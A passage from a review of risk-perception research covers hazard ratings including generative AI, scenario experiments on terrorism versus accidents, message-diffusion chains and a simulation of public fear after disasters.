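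In the car study, the positions also matched the rates at which owners brought their vehicles in for repair, which is valuable evidence that such ratings predict behaviour. But it is not direct evidence about signal value, because owners who comply with a recall may only be protecting themselves from a dangerous car, without concluding anything about future defects.

### Averages and individuals

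The most persistent critic of this research is Lennart Sjöberg, a psychologist at the Stockholm School of Economics. In *Factors in Risk Perception*, Sjöberg (2000) says the standard model explains only about 20% of the variance in raw ratings (a measure of how much they differ). *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches* gives the same figure and attributes the model's apparent success to "a statistical illusion" that comes from using average ratings instead of individual ones.

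A calculation shows how averages can have this effect. Suppose 78 people share a view of 30 hazards in which dread and perceived risk are perfectly correlated. Each person also adds their own quirks to every rating, and the variance of the quirks is 1.2 times that of the shared view. For individual ratings, the correlation between dread and risk is 1/(1 + 1.2), or .45, so dread explains about 21% of the variance. Averaging over 78 people divides the variance of the quirks by 78, so the correlation rises to 1/(1 + 1.2/78), or .98, and dread explains 97%.

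Both percentages describe the same people. The lower one shows how well dread predicts one person's opinion of one hazard, and the higher one shows how well it predicts which hazards the public as a whole will think risky. The higher one matters more for a theory of ripple effects, because sales and regulations reflect many people at once. But averages can hide a small group that is far more alarmed than everyone else, and that group may be enough to start a lawsuit or a protest.

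Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007) point out in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm* that most studies that stopped averaging also switched from comparing hazards to comparing people. Critics of averaging have often not separated these two changes. Comparing hazards tests whether the hazards people dread are the ones they consider risky, while comparing people tests whether those who most dread a single hazard, such as nuclear power, consider it riskier than other people do. A weak relation between dread and perceived risk across people does not refute a strong one across hazards.

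A recent survey of digital dangers contains both kinds of result. In *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) asked 300 Italian workers to rate seven hazards, including malware, phishing and generative AI. When the researchers compared people within each hazard, dread correlated with overall risk at between .26 and .47, so it explained 7% to 22% of the variance, much as Sjöberg would expect. Across the average ratings of the seven hazards, the correlation is about .75. Seven hazards are too few for a reliable estimate, but the gap matches the calculation above in size and direction.

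*Participant-focused analysis (2008)* also supports the older model, concluding that the model's factors may explain differences between individuals better than researchers had thought. But the two factors it uses are catastrophic potential and social and personal exposure. It therefore offers little support for unknown risk, the factor that had the higher correlation with signal value in 1984.

Several research teams have repeated the hazard ratings. *Risk Perception in Poland* summarizes earlier comparisons in which the groups of traits were similar, though not identical, in Hungary, Norway and the United States. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, revisited the original 1978 ratings. These studies concern technologies and activities, so they do not test whether people still judge the signal value of accidents as the students did in 1984.

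Sjöberg (2006), in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, argues that such replications prove little because nearly all of them use the same misleading method. Drawing on several decades of work, he also concludes that novelty has little weight in perceived risk and that researchers have measured dread badly. He thinks a better model would include other factors, such as whether a technology seems unnatural. Sjöberg (2002), in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, adds the sense that people are tampering with nature. His own model, built on attitudes, fear and general sensitivity to risk, explained more than 30% to 40% of the variance for nuclear power. Some of that gain may be circular, because attitude is close to what the model is meant to explain.

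Sjöberg's point that novelty does little to raise perceived risk looks right. In the Italian data, how unknown generative AI seemed to people had almost no relation to how risky they thought it was (a correlation of –.05). But perceived risk is different from signal value. A person may consider a new technology fairly safe because nothing has gone wrong yet, and still revise that opinion sharply after the first accident. Sjöberg's evidence about perceived risk therefore doesn't show how people will respond to an accident.

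### Where people place AI

Recent studies agree that AI seems new and uncertain, but few measure this directly. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception (2026)*, a study of a large national sample of American adults, describes AI as typically high in novelty and low in perceived control, in contrast to traffic, which is familiar. This description comes from the study's theory, which also holds that people who find one technology threatening tend to worry about others with similar traits.

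Other surveys borrow the approach without the dread and unknown scales. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic experts how likely, risky, beneficial and desirable they judged 71 possible AI developments, from AI creating many jobs to AI considering humans a threat. The public saw more risk and less benefit than the experts did. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* examines what people think is at stake if an AI system makes a mistake in a given task, and notes that people may not regard AI as a hazard at all.

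Carbone and colleagues did use both scales. In April 2025 their participants, about half of whom worked in information technology, rated each hazard from 1 to 7 on nine traits. The first three columns of numbers in the table below show their averages. The last column is a rough calculation that uses the 1984 correlations as weights. It takes each hazard's distance from the average of the seven in standard deviations (a measure of spread), multiplies the distance for dread by .58 and the distance for unknown risk by .71, and adds the results.

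| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread | Unknown risk | Implied signal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 | +1.5 |
| Online identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 | +0.5 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 | +0.3 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 | +0.1 |
| Theft of login details | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 | –0.3 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 | –0.9 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 | –1.3 |

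Generative AI has by far the highest implied signal value of the seven hazards, although people rated it the second least risky. Nearly all of its signal value comes from unknown risk, since its dread score is close to average. The researchers also sorted participants into four groups with different rating patterns, and AI was the least familiar and most uncertain hazard across the groups. The result is therefore not just an effect of averaging over people who disagree.

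AI scores no more than half a point above the middle of the scale on both dread and unknown risk, so its position is less extreme than "high dread, high unknown risk" may suggest. The survey compared AI only with other digital dangers, not with nuclear reactors or chemical plants, so the data cannot show whether an AI accident would be as strong a signal as a small release of radiation. The weights come from students who rated other hazards four decades earlier.

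With those reservations, the ratings predict that people will raise their estimate of future harm more after an AI failure than after a phishing attack that does the same modest damage. People rate AI's overall risk as moderate, but that would do little to limit the increase, because the rating seems to rest on little knowledge. A researcher could test this prediction by asking the same people for their estimates before and after they read about each event, which no study of average hazard ratings does.

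Not every AI failure will probably have this effect. The questionnaire described generative AI as software that creates text, images and video, and gave chatbots and image generators as examples, so its results may not extend to AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Even with chatbots, an invented quotation may by now be as familiar as a bus skidding on ice. The railway and car studies suggest that people will see larger warnings in unexpected kinds of failure, especially if they think the damage could spread uncontrollably and the developer should have foreseen it.

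## Scenario experiments: the same harm caused by accident or by attack

The 1984 rating studies covered only accidents, so they did not show whether people take the same kind of warning from deliberate harm. A fair comparison keeps the damage the same and changes the cause, which researchers can do with invented news reports but hardly ever with real disasters. William Burns and Paul Slovic ran such an experiment in 2004, according to the University of Oregon's *UO psychology professor studies risk, including public response to terrorism*. They published it as a chapter, *Predicting and Modelling Public Response to a Terrorist Strike* (2010).

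### The theme park study

Rosoff and John (2009), in *Risk Perception*, gave 121 business students at a Californian university, about half of them men, short reports of a disaster at a local theme park. Each student read sixteen reports, which covered every combination of four features with two versions each. The researchers also randomly divided the students into six groups of about twenty. Within each group, all the reports had the same death toll, and either all or none of them included one extra detail. Across the six groups, there were 96 different scenarios.

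| Feature | Terrorist scenarios | Other scenarios | Versions each student saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Terrorism | Not terrorism | Both |
| Means of harm | Explosion or infectious disease | The same | Both |
| Motive | To free prisoners, or only to spread fear | None (unintentional), or criminal | Both |
| Victims | Government officials or tourists | The same | Both |
| Extra detail | Suicide attack or not | Negligence or not | One |
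| Deaths | 0, 15 or 495 | The same | One |

Slovic (2016), in *Psychological Perspectives on Terrorism, National Security, and Human rights*, calls this a pilot study and reproduces two of the reports. In one, a suicide bomber kills at least 495 tourists, and an international terrorist group claims responsibility and promises to frighten all Americans. In the other, a terrorist has released anthrax near a party of government officials. Nobody has died, and the group behind the attack demands the release of its imprisoned members.

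The students rated from 1 to 9 how much at risk they would feel, how well they could protect themselves, and how much they would trust both first responders and government officials to reduce the danger quickly. They also chose how far they would avoid public places, from not at all to staying away from work, and answered questions about following the news and contacting friends, family or the emergency services.

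Whether the event was terrorism and the means of harm influenced the answers most, followed by the extra detail of suicide or negligence, and then the motive and the victims. The number of deaths made little difference after controlling for the other features. Students felt more at risk after terrorism than after the other events, worried more about their safety, and were more inclined to avoid public places and leave the area. These responses were also stronger for anthrax than for a bomb.

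Terrorism lowered students' trust in first responders but raised their trust in government officials, whereas anthrax lowered both. The higher trust in officials fits the idea that accidents reflect badly on the people in charge, while people blame attacks on an enemy. But the question was only about reducing the danger quickly, and students may have thought a president or governor was better equipped to deal with terrorists than with a gas explosion.

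### Deaths

The weak effect of deaths agrees with the earlier finding that worry follows information more than death tolls. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because each student saw only one death toll. A student who reads sixteen reports with 15 deaths each can compare reports that involve terrorism with those that don't, but has no other death toll to compare with 15.

The design also made an effect of deaths harder to detect. About 40 students saw each death toll, and groups of that size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two tolls only if it is at least 0.6 standard deviations. The effect of terrorism was easier to detect because researchers could compare each student's ratings of the two kinds of event. If students' average ratings for the two kinds correlate at .5, a difference of about 0.25 standard deviations is enough for the same 80% chance. The effects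 of suicide and negligence were just as hard to detect as the effect of deaths but still ranked third, which suggests that they were substantial.

A death toll of zero also means different things in different reports. When a bomb kills nobody, readers know that the worst is over. But the anthrax release had happened sixteen days earlier, and some of the officials might have come into contact with it, so a reader could reasonably expect deaths to follow.

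The 1984 study of ten invented accidents has a smaller sample, but it is better evidence on this point because each woman rated accidents with very different death tolls.

### Terrorism and intent

The experiment mainly compared terrorism with a mixture of crimes and accidents, although it is often summarized as a comparison of attacks with accidents. Of the sixteen reports, eight described terrorism, four described a deliberate crime and four described something unintentional.

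The low published rank of motive is therefore compatible with intent being the main reason why terrorism alarmed the students. Suppose they gave an average risk rating of 4 to the accidents, 6 to the crimes and 7 to terrorism of either kind. Intent would then raise the rating by 2 points, and the step from ordinary crime to terrorism would add just 1 more. In the overall averages, however, terrorism would appear to add 2 points, because the non-terrorist reports average 5. Motive would appear to add only 1, because it makes a difference of 2 points in the non-terrorist half (crime against accident) and none in the terrorist half (freeing prisoners against spreading fear).

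Even a clean comparison of crime with accident would not isolate signal value. An attack gives people someone to hate and may offend their sense of justice. Either reaction could raise their ratings of risk or worry without changing what they expect to happen next. The psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske found that people judge an intended harm to be larger than an identical unintended one. If students in the theme park study did the same, the harms they perceived were unequal, even though the reports gave equal numbers of deaths.

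The terrorist reports also contained more information about what might happen next. In both published examples, an organized group survives the attack and announces what it wants, so it was reasonable for readers to expect another attack. A report of an exploding propane tank gives no similar reason to expect another explosion unless it adds that other parks have the same tank. To separate expectation from outrage, researchers could tell some readers that the attacker had no allies and is dead, and tell others that the faulty tank is in use at fifty parks. If the attack still caused more alarm, outrage would be the more likely reason.

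The study's date also matters, because three years after the attacks of September 2001, American students had unusual reasons to react to the word "terrorist". Slovic told a university magazine in 2008 that terrorism was not new, but that "it's new on our radar screen". If signal value depends on novelty, the effect of terrorism should weaken as people get used to it, so a repeat of the study today might show a smaller gap.

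For a simulation in *The Diffusion of Fear*, Burns and Slovic (2008) later set the risk signal at 1 for an anthrax attack, 0.8 for a bomb and 0.3 for a propane explosion. They drew on the survey and on conversations with first responders. The values probably include some outrage and blame along with the signal.

### Negligent accidents

Attacks do not always send a stronger signal than accidents, because negligence changes what people infer from an accident about future risk. Burns, Slovic and colleagues (1993), in *Incorporating structural models into research on the social amplification of risk*, concluded that the public response to an event appears to depend on whether people think incompetent managers caused it and whether they see it as a signal of future risk.

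In the earlier example of a technology with good or bad managers, the same physical harm can lead to very different forecasts, depending on what an inquiry finds. After one accident, the chance of another in the coming year is about 10.7%. That rises to 20% if the inquiry establishes that the managers were negligent and are still in charge. If it clears them, the chance falls to 1%, which is lower than before the accident.

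A negligent accident should therefore alarm people more than an attack by one person who had no allies, got past sound defences and is now dead. The theme park study does not clearly test this prediction. Suicide occurred only in the terrorist scenarios, where the dead attacker might belong to a surviving group, and the published ranking combines suicide and negligence into one feature. The ranking shows that this combined feature mattered, but not whether negligence made an accident as alarming as an attack.

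### Asking what an attack portends

None of the questions Slovic lists from the theme park study is about whether the event was a sign of more to come. "How much at risk would you feel?" is close, but a person can feel at risk because a particular bomber is still at large, without learning anything about the danger of bombings in general.

An experiment on attacks against public transport came closer. The researchers recruited 512 Americans from a panel run by Decision Research, the institute that Slovic heads, and kept the 430 who passed an attention check. Each person read one of three mock news stories set in Los Angeles, about a bomb exploding on a city bus, a cyberattack that made a train crash, or a bomb exploding in an airport terminal. They then rated how much at risk they would feel in the next 30 days. They also rated how far the attack would be a sign that the danger to that transport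 system was greater than they had thought, which is close to a definition of signal value.

The researchers combined the two answers into one score for perceived risk. The score was 0.39 standard deviations higher for the train story than for the bus story, so a randomly chosen reader of the train story would score above a randomly chosen reader of the bus story about 61% of the time. The airport story scored lower than the bus story by a similar amount. Fear and anger did not differ significantly between the stories.

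The researchers had expected the cyberattack to seem riskier because it was new, as signal value also predicts. People already know that terrorists put bombs on buses, but few have thought about a hacker crashing a train. The cyberattack also raised perceived risk without raising fear, which suggests that readers were learning something rather than just reacting to a more frightening picture. The evidence for novelty is only suggestive, though, because the two stories differed in the vehicle and the kind of crash as well as the method.

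Signal value might also explain the low score for the airport, since Americans have associated aviation with terrorism for decades. The researchers suggest more simply that most people seldom visit airports. That would lower answers about personal risk in the next 30 days, but not necessarily answers about what the attack was a sign of, and the combined score doesn't separate the two. Also, 335 of the participants had read about another imaginary aviation attack about two weeks earlier, so an attack at an airport was no longer new to many of them.

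In the same experiment, people who were more afraid perceived more risk, and people who felt more fear or perceived more risk tended to cancel more of four imaginary trips. Angrier people tended to cancel fewer. Fear was higher among people who already considered terrorism a threat to their quality of life, but trust in the Department of Homeland Security, the agency responsible for preventing attacks, did not reliably predict any of these reactions. These links held for all three stories.

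The researchers assumed in their model that fear influences perceived risk, not the reverse. But people reported both after reading the story, and the researchers had randomized only which story each person read, not how afraid they were. Someone may first conclude that more attacks are likely and then become afraid. The links between fear and perceived risk would look much the same, but the fear would be a result of the signal.

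Rosoff and John describe another experiment, in which 120 psychology students read about attacks with a radioactive "dirty bomb" and estimated the probability of a similar attack. They report results for perceived risk, worry and staying at home, but not for that estimate. Participants in this experiment and the one on transport were asked what an attack suggested about future events, but neither experiment included an accident for comparison. The study that did compare an accident with an attack did not include such a question.

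### Fear, probability and panic

In a national survey of 1,000 people by Rosoff and John, perceived risk was more closely related to estimates of likelihood than to estimates of deaths, for both terrorist and other events. It was most closely related to "disaster potential", so severity also mattered. The result for likelihood suggests that people consider probability when they judge risk, contrary to Burns's argument in Cato Unbound that they neglect it after an attack. If Burns is right, a measure of signal value would miss most of what drives the public response.

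In *The Dynamics of Risk Perception for Soft Target Terrorism*, Baucum, John and colleagues (2018) followed the same people through real attacks. They surveyed an American panel six times between June and November 2016 and analysed the answers of the 496 people who responded to every question. Participants judged how likely a shooting or a bombing was in the next six months, how bad its effects would be, and how much risk it posed to the country. During the first round, a gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, Florida.

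The shooting had a moderate effect on perceived risk but none on reported fear or on precautions, such as avoiding crowds, changing travel plans or buying a gun. A public prone to panic would have reported more fear and more precautions. The result for precautions is weak evidence, though, because people reported what they had done over the previous six months, and few could have changed that answer within days of the shooting. The questions about fear asked how often people had felt anxious, worried or frightened, and those answers also tend to change slowly.

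Baucum and colleagues also used the six rounds to test which answers predicted later ones. Perceived risk was predicted mostly by people's earlier estimates of how likely an attack was, and precautions only by earlier fear. The first result contradicts a simple version of probability neglect, but the wording may partly explain it, since people can easily treat "how likely" and "how much risk" as the same question. The result for precautions is closer to what Sunstein would expect, and it matters for ripple effects because they come from what people do. An attack that did not frighten people could make them think another was more likely without changing their behaviour.

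It is harder to say whether the reaction to Orlando was proportionate. Participants chose phrases such as "somewhat likely" instead of giving probabilities, so we can't compare the change in their answers with the change Bayes' rule implies. The study supports the modest claim that many people adjusted their opinion of the danger and kept their ordinary habits.

A message given in advance can also soften people's reactions to attacks. Slovic reports an experiment on a nationwide panel in which some people were warned that they might hear claims that terrorists could strike at will. The message acknowledged that attacks would sometimes happen, but said that the authorities had stopped many, and urged people not to let terrorists manipulate them. After a simulated attack on an airliner, those who had received the message showed less fear and avoidance, and more confidence in the security agencies.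 The effect lasted, and it extended to the Boston Marathon bombing, which happened during the study. This is evidence against the idea that a vivid attack overwhelms everything else people know, although the message appealed to their pride as well as giving them reasons to be calm.

Other people's behaviour can influence the public as much as officials' actions do. In the dirty-bomb experiment, Rosoff and John varied whether the crowd stayed calm or panicked and whether the government took action. The crowd's reaction accounted for 31% of the variation in perceived personal risk that the other factors left unexplained, while the government's response had no detectable effect. The government's response had somewhat more influence on whether students would stay at home, accounting for 9% by the same measure, but the crowd's reaction accounted for 25%.

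## Chain experiments and simulation: how a signal spreads and fades

Most people hear about an accident or attack from somebody else, who may forget parts of the story or add an opinion. Scenario experiments leave out this retelling because every participant reads the report directly. In a chain experiment, one person reads about a risk and tells a second, who tells a third, so researchers can compare what the last person hears with what the first person read.

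### Messages about triclosan

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, ran 15 chains of up to ten people who discussed triclosan, an antibacterial agent whose safety was in dispute. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles with differing views of triclosan, then discussed it with the second person for as long as they liked. The second person then talked to the third, and so on.

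The researchers identified 61 pieces of information in the conversations and followed each one down the chains. In a typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 of them. Thirteen survived the next step and three reached the end, all distorted. People further along added seven new pieces, two of which lasted. The chains also came to focus on different topics, with one concentrating on breast-feeding and another on Greenpeace protests.

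Reassuring statements disappeared faster than alarming ones. According to the researchers' fitted curves, about 24% of the alarming statements remained by the tenth person, but only about 11% of the reassuring ones. A message that began with equal numbers of each would by then be about 69% alarming. People who thought triclosan was dangerous tended to pass on a more alarming version than they had heard, though this link was weak (a correlation of .25).

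It is less clear that the listeners became more worried. Almost nobody had heard of triclosan, so the researchers first asked about chemicals in food and cosmetics in general, and asked about triclosan only afterwards. Part of any change in concern may come from asking a different question. On a scale from 0 to 1, their fitted line predicts a change in concern of .45 × (message negativity – earlier concern) – .14. For someone with the average starting concern of .65 who hears a message that is 80% negative, the predicted change is .45 × .15 – .14, or about –.07, a slight drop in concern.

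Moussaïd and colleagues left the .14 out of their computer simulation, so the same case produces a rise of .07 there. In the simulation, a neutral message that passes among like-minded people comes to match what they already thought. The experiment is better evidence about what people pass on than about what they end up believing.

A follow-up study, *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* (Popovic, Bentele and colleagues, 2020), examined a single step of the chain. In it, 141 people rated their concern about triclosan before and after reading articles about it, and wrote a message to someone else. Concern rose by 23 points out of 100 in the control group, which was reasonable because 81% of the statements that took a side in the articles were negative. Other participants first had to give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of an audience. Their concern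 rose by only 11 points, and they wrote less alarming messages. This counts against the idea that a public under stress inflates every warning. But the stress was unrelated to triclosan, and the participants who felt most stressed were also more concerned and wrote more alarming messages.

### Returning the original facts

If a message drifts because people forget or misremember the facts, giving them the facts again should correct it. Jagiello and Hills (2018) tested this in *Bad News Has Wings* with 154 people in 14 chains, seven about nuclear energy and seven about food additives, which participants dreaded less. The first person in each chain read four articles that balanced positive and negative statements, and each person then wrote a message for the next.

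After the fifth person, each chain split into two branches of three people. In one branch, the sixth person received the fifth person's message and the original articles. In the other, the sixth person received only the message.

| Result | Nuclear energy | Food additives |
|---|---|---|
| Statements lost at each step | 37% | 35% |
| Statements distorted at each step | 43% | 46% |
| New statements at each step | 45% | 37% |
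| Negative share of statements that took a side | 74% | 65% |

Returning the articles made the messages more accurate. The sixth person distorted 20% of the statements with the articles and 61% without them, and also added more new material. But the messages about nuclear energy remained more negative than those at the start of the chain, and the two branches did not differ significantly in how negative they were. Each branch had only seven people at this point on nuclear energy, so the comparison would probably miss any improvement of less than about one and a half standard deviations. This evidence is too weak to support Jagiello and Hills's conclusion that the articles did nothing to correct the bias.

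Messages about nuclear energy were more negative overall than messages about food additives, but the evidence doesn't support their further conclusion that negativity grows faster for dreaded risks. Negativity increased significantly along the chain for nuclear energy and not for food additives, but a direct test found no significant difference between the two increases. Perceived risk still rose about equally for both topics, by an average of 13 points out of 100. People who already knew more about a topic changed their minds less after reading negative messages, so giving people facts may work better before they hear alarming messages than after.

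Neither experiment involved an accident or an attack. If news of such events travels in the same way, details such as which valve failed or whether the attacker had allies may soon drop out, and someone late in the chain may receive the alarm without the information needed to judge it. In ordinary life, though, people hear about a disaster many times and from several sources, which a single chain leaves out.

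### A simulated city

Burns and Slovic used a simulation to study how long a whole population stays afraid, which chain experiments do not show. They modelled a city of one million adults over the six months after a disaster at a theme park. The disaster is an anthrax attack, a bombing or an accidental propane explosion, and each kills 500 of the 1,000 people it puts in danger. Some inputs came from the student survey described in the previous section, and many others were the researchers' own judgements.

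The simulation sorts people into three groups. Everyone begins in the "status quo" group, with their usual level of worry. News and conversation move people into the "concerned" group and then into the "fearful" group, whose members are highly anxious and may take unwise precautions. Reassurance from social services, religious groups and others returns fearful people to the concerned group, and concerned people return to the status quo group after about 15 days on average.

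Several feedback loops speed up or slow down these movements, and conversation is the fastest. When perceived risk is 80 out of 100, each concerned person discusses the event with two people a day and can persuade 90% of those who are not yet concerned, or up to 1.8 people a day. At a perceived risk of 50, each discusses it with 0.4 people a day and can persuade 50% of those not yet concerned, or at most 0.2 people a day. Fear also leads to more investigation and news coverage, which raise perceived risk and so make further news and conversation more persuasive. The spread slows as concerned people run out of others to tell and as rising fear brings more reassurance.

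The risk signal enters at only one point, the equation for how much effort the authorities put into investigating:

Daily increase in investigation = (.10 × casualties + .85 × risk signal + .05 × fear) × unused resources / delay

Casualties, signal and fear each run from 0 to 1, and investigation is a percentage of the available resources. The casualty score reaches its maximum at 100 deaths, so 500 deaths score the same as 100. The delay grows as the weeks pass. An investigation also shrinks each day at a rate that depends on its length, so a 60-day investigation loses a sixtieth of its current level.

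| Event | Risk signal | Signal term (.85 × signal) | Signal and casualty terms | Length of investigation | Fearful after two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax attack | 1 | .85 | .95 | 60 days | 44% |
| Bombing | .8 | .68 | .78 | 30 days | 24% |
| Propane explosion | .3 | .255 | .355 | 10 days | 20% |

The results in the last column assume a "community intervention delay" of three days. Two months after the anthrax attack, 20% of the city is still fearful if the delay is one day, and 62% if it is five days.

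### Which results follow from the inputs

The simulation is not evidence that attacks frighten people more than accidents, because Burns and Slovic gave the attacks higher signals and longer investigations from the start. In the equation, an anthrax attack that killed and frightened nobody would still score .85, while a propane explosion that killed thousands and terrified the whole city would score at most .405 (.10 + .255 + .05). Burns and Slovic also gave information more than eight times the weight of deaths.

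The finding that perceived risk rises quickly and falls slowly is also an input to the model. If perceived risk is 50 points too low for the current investigation, the model corrects it at a rate that would close the gap in an eighth of a day. If it is 50 points too high, the rate would close the gap in seven days, which is 56 times as long.

The effect of community help follows almost as directly. In the equations, the intervention delay sets how fast help works throughout the six months, not how long people wait for it to arrive. With a five-day delay, reassurance calms people at a fifth of the speed it does with a one-day delay. The researchers also assumed that communities aim to bring fear down only to 10% of the population. Delays of one, three and five days leave fear 10, 34 and 52 points above that floor, or 10 to 11.3 points per day of delay. Quick help may well matter, but the simulated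 result mostly reflects an assumption about how well help works.

Other results are less obvious from the inputs. Fear peaks at about the same level after the bombing as after the anthrax attack, although the bombing has a weaker signal. In both cases the authorities soon commit nearly all their resources, so a stronger signal can barely increase their response. Perceived risk also changes more slowly when people are less aware of the event, so once television coverage fades, the public is slow to notice that the investigation is winding down.

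### Unfinished investigations

Two months after the anthrax attack, the investigation still takes up 52% of the city's resources. Fear declines more slowly after the anthrax attack than after the bombing, and Burns and Slovic attribute this largely to the long investigation. However, they changed the signal and the length of the investigation together, so their results do not isolate the effect of length.

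The equations can be used to roughly separate the effect of the type of event from that of the investigation's length. From day 28, the delay in the investigation equation stays at 100 days, and each investigation moves towards the level where its daily gains equal its daily losses. Leaving out the small fear term, that level is about 36% for the anthrax attack and 3% for the propane explosion. If the two events swapped investigation lengths, it would be about 9% for the attack and 18% for the explosion. A slow inquiry into an accident would therefore probably leave people afraid for longer than a quick inquiry into an attack.

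The simulation has no term for what investigators find, even though people have reason to stay worried until somebody finds the cause. Perceived risk follows the amount of investigating, so a ten-day inquiry would calm the city just as quickly if it found the same faulty tank at fifty other parks.

The real anthrax letters of autumn 2001, which killed five people, give some support to the idea that an unsolved case prolongs worry. In late November the authorities still did not know who had sent them. Gallup's *Concern About Anthrax Exposure Remains Low* reports that 34% of Americans were worried about exposure in mid-October and 33% in late November. Over the same five weeks, worry about becoming a victim of terrorism fell from 43% to 35%, according to Gallup's *Fear of Terrorism Subsides Despite Persistent Concerns About Nation's Security*. Worry about anthrax may not have fallen too because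 the case was unsolved, or because the news in November included another death and a contaminated letter to a senator.

Expectations and worry did not always move together. In early November, Gallup found that 29% of Americans thought they or a family member were likely to be exposed, up from 20% in October, although nobody had reported a new case for a week. Worry had not changed. A model in which perceived risk drives fear so strongly cannot easily produce that result.

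### The comparison with September 2001

Burns and Slovic compared the simulation with a national survey taken two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In the survey, 21% of people said they were very afraid and 23% said they were somewhat afraid. The total, 44%, is the same as the simulated figure for anthrax, though Burns and Slovic warn that the two numbers may not measure fear in the same way.

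The match between the simulation and the survey is weak evidence for the model. The survey followed a different kind of attack and covered a whole country, most of it far from the damage. Its 44% figure also includes people who were "somewhat afraid", who fit the simulation's "concerned" group at least as well as its "fearful" one. The simulated figure also depends on the three-day intervention delay. With a delay of one or five days, it would have differed from the survey figure by 24 or 18 points, respectively.

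In Gallup's polls, worry about terrorism peaked at 59% in early October, whereas simulated fear exceeds 85% within days. By late November, 35% were worried, but only 8% were very worried. Much of this worry predated the attacks, since 24% had given the same answers in April 2000. The simulated city starts with nobody concerned or fearful, so all later fear in it results from the event.

Polls about anthrax itself match the simulation less closely. In late November, only 7% of Americans were very worried about exposure. In an earlier Harvard survey, 9% thought that they or a close relative would probably catch anthrax within a year, while 73% thought so about flu (Harvard Gazette, 2001). A national sample understates the reaction where the letters arrived. *The Impact of Anthrax Incidents in Three Metropolitan Areas* (Blendon, Benson and colleagues, 2001) found residents of Washington and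 the Trenton area especially affected. Five deaths from letters are also a much smaller event than 500 deaths in one city, so these polls cannot refute the simulation either.

In his later slides, *Public Response*, Burns (2009) puts the half-life of simulated fear, the time it takes to fall by half, at 60 days. He gives half-lives of 45 days for the loss of rail passengers after the London bombings of 2005 and about 90 days for the loss of American air travel after September 2001. These figures make a recovery over months plausible, but they do not test the signal values, because the simulated half-life depends heavily on the assumed length of the investigation and speed of help.

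### Models that include distrust

Burns and Slovic left out public trust in leaders, and later models have produced different results on how much it matters. Giardini and Vilone (2021), in *Opinion Dynamics and Collective Risk Perception*, simulated 1,000 people who form opinions about a possible disaster from official statements, the media and each other. Alarming information spread more easily than reassuring information, and people's sensitivity to risk affected their final opinions more than their trust in institutions did. The shape of the social network hardly mattered. The easier spread of alarming information is again partly built into the model, because the researchers assumed that people who think a disaster likely talk about it more.

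Distrust has a much larger effect in the model in *Managing the social amplification of risk* (Busby and Onggo, 2012), which concerns outbreaks of animal diseases that can infect people. Busby and Onggo began with interviews and focus groups. When participants heard an expert assessment, they found reasons to think the experts were exaggerating the risk or playing it down, instead of correcting their own opinions.

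In the model, officials who think the public exaggerates risks reduce the figures they announce. If they are 90% confident that the public exaggerates tenfold, they divide their own estimate by 10 to the power 0.9, or about eight. The public notices that official figures are always lower than its own, concludes that officials play risks down, and adjusts the figures upwards.

Without this mutual suspicion, the public's estimate of the risk peaks at eight times the experts'. With it, the peak is more than 40 times as high. The peak is nearly 400 times as high when confusing official statements and growing distrust also lead people to give those statements less weight. In that version, public worry barely falls after the outbreak ends. The exact multiples mean little, because Busby and Onggo had to guess many of the settings, and their plausible values for distrust range from 1 to 100. But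 the mechanism gives reason to doubt the earlier simulation's assumption that reassurance always calms people. When the public already suspects officials of playing down a danger, a reassuring statement can add to the suspicion.

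## Records of real events: what predicted the wider consequences

In the simulations, the researchers chose how strong a signal each event would send. Records of real events can show whether events with stronger signals had larger consequences. The most thorough such study, by Burns and colleagues, combined newspaper archives with ratings by students and experts.

### The hazard events

The researchers searched the index of The New York Times and chose 108 events from between 1976 and 1987, nearly all of them in North America. They took about the same number from each class in a classification of technological hazards, rather than choosing at random, so that plane crashes, vaccines, mercury releases and nuclear plants would all appear. Some events were accidents, and others were reports of a possible danger, such as a survey that found radon in houses.

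Other papers from the same project use more events. *Social amplification of risk*, an analysis of media and public response written with radioactive waste in mind, draws on a database of 128 events. Burns and colleagues do not mention the other twenty or explain why they used fewer.

| Factor | What it consists of | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Event scale | People exposed, area affected | A physicist, a chemist and a geographer |
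| Casualties | People hurt or killed | The same three experts |
| Property damage | Cost of the damage | The same three experts |
| Media coverage | Number of follow-up stories, how long they ran, days until half had appeared | A news database |
| Risk signal | Future risk, perceived incompetence of the managers | Students at the University of Oregon |
| Public response | Worry, willingness to act, political involvement | Students at the University of Oregon |
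| Societal impact | Political impact, economic impact | Twelve experts in risk, journalism, law and politics |

The students read each event in a line or so, without names or places. One item was "Child suffers brain damage from routine vaccination."

Deaths hardly influenced the students' answers. When a collision between a van and a pickup truck killed five people, their willingness to do something about the risk averaged 1.15 on a scale from 0 to 8. When the pesticide ethylene dibromide turned up in flour and pancake mix, it averaged 5.08. Across all the events, worry had a correlation of –.04 with casualties, .64 with future risk and .56 with perceived incompetence.

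### The structural model

Burns and colleagues then fitted a structural model, a set of linked equations that researchers usually draw as boxes joined by arrows. Each arrow has a coefficient, which is .32 for the arrow from media coverage to societal impact. If the other factors stay the same, an event with coverage one standard deviation higher tends to have an impact .32 standard deviations higher.

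A factor can also work indirectly. To find the size of an indirect effect, one multiplies the coefficients along the route, and then adds up the routes. Event scale reaches societal impact by three routes:

- Larger events get more coverage, and coverage raises impact: .35 × .32 = .11.
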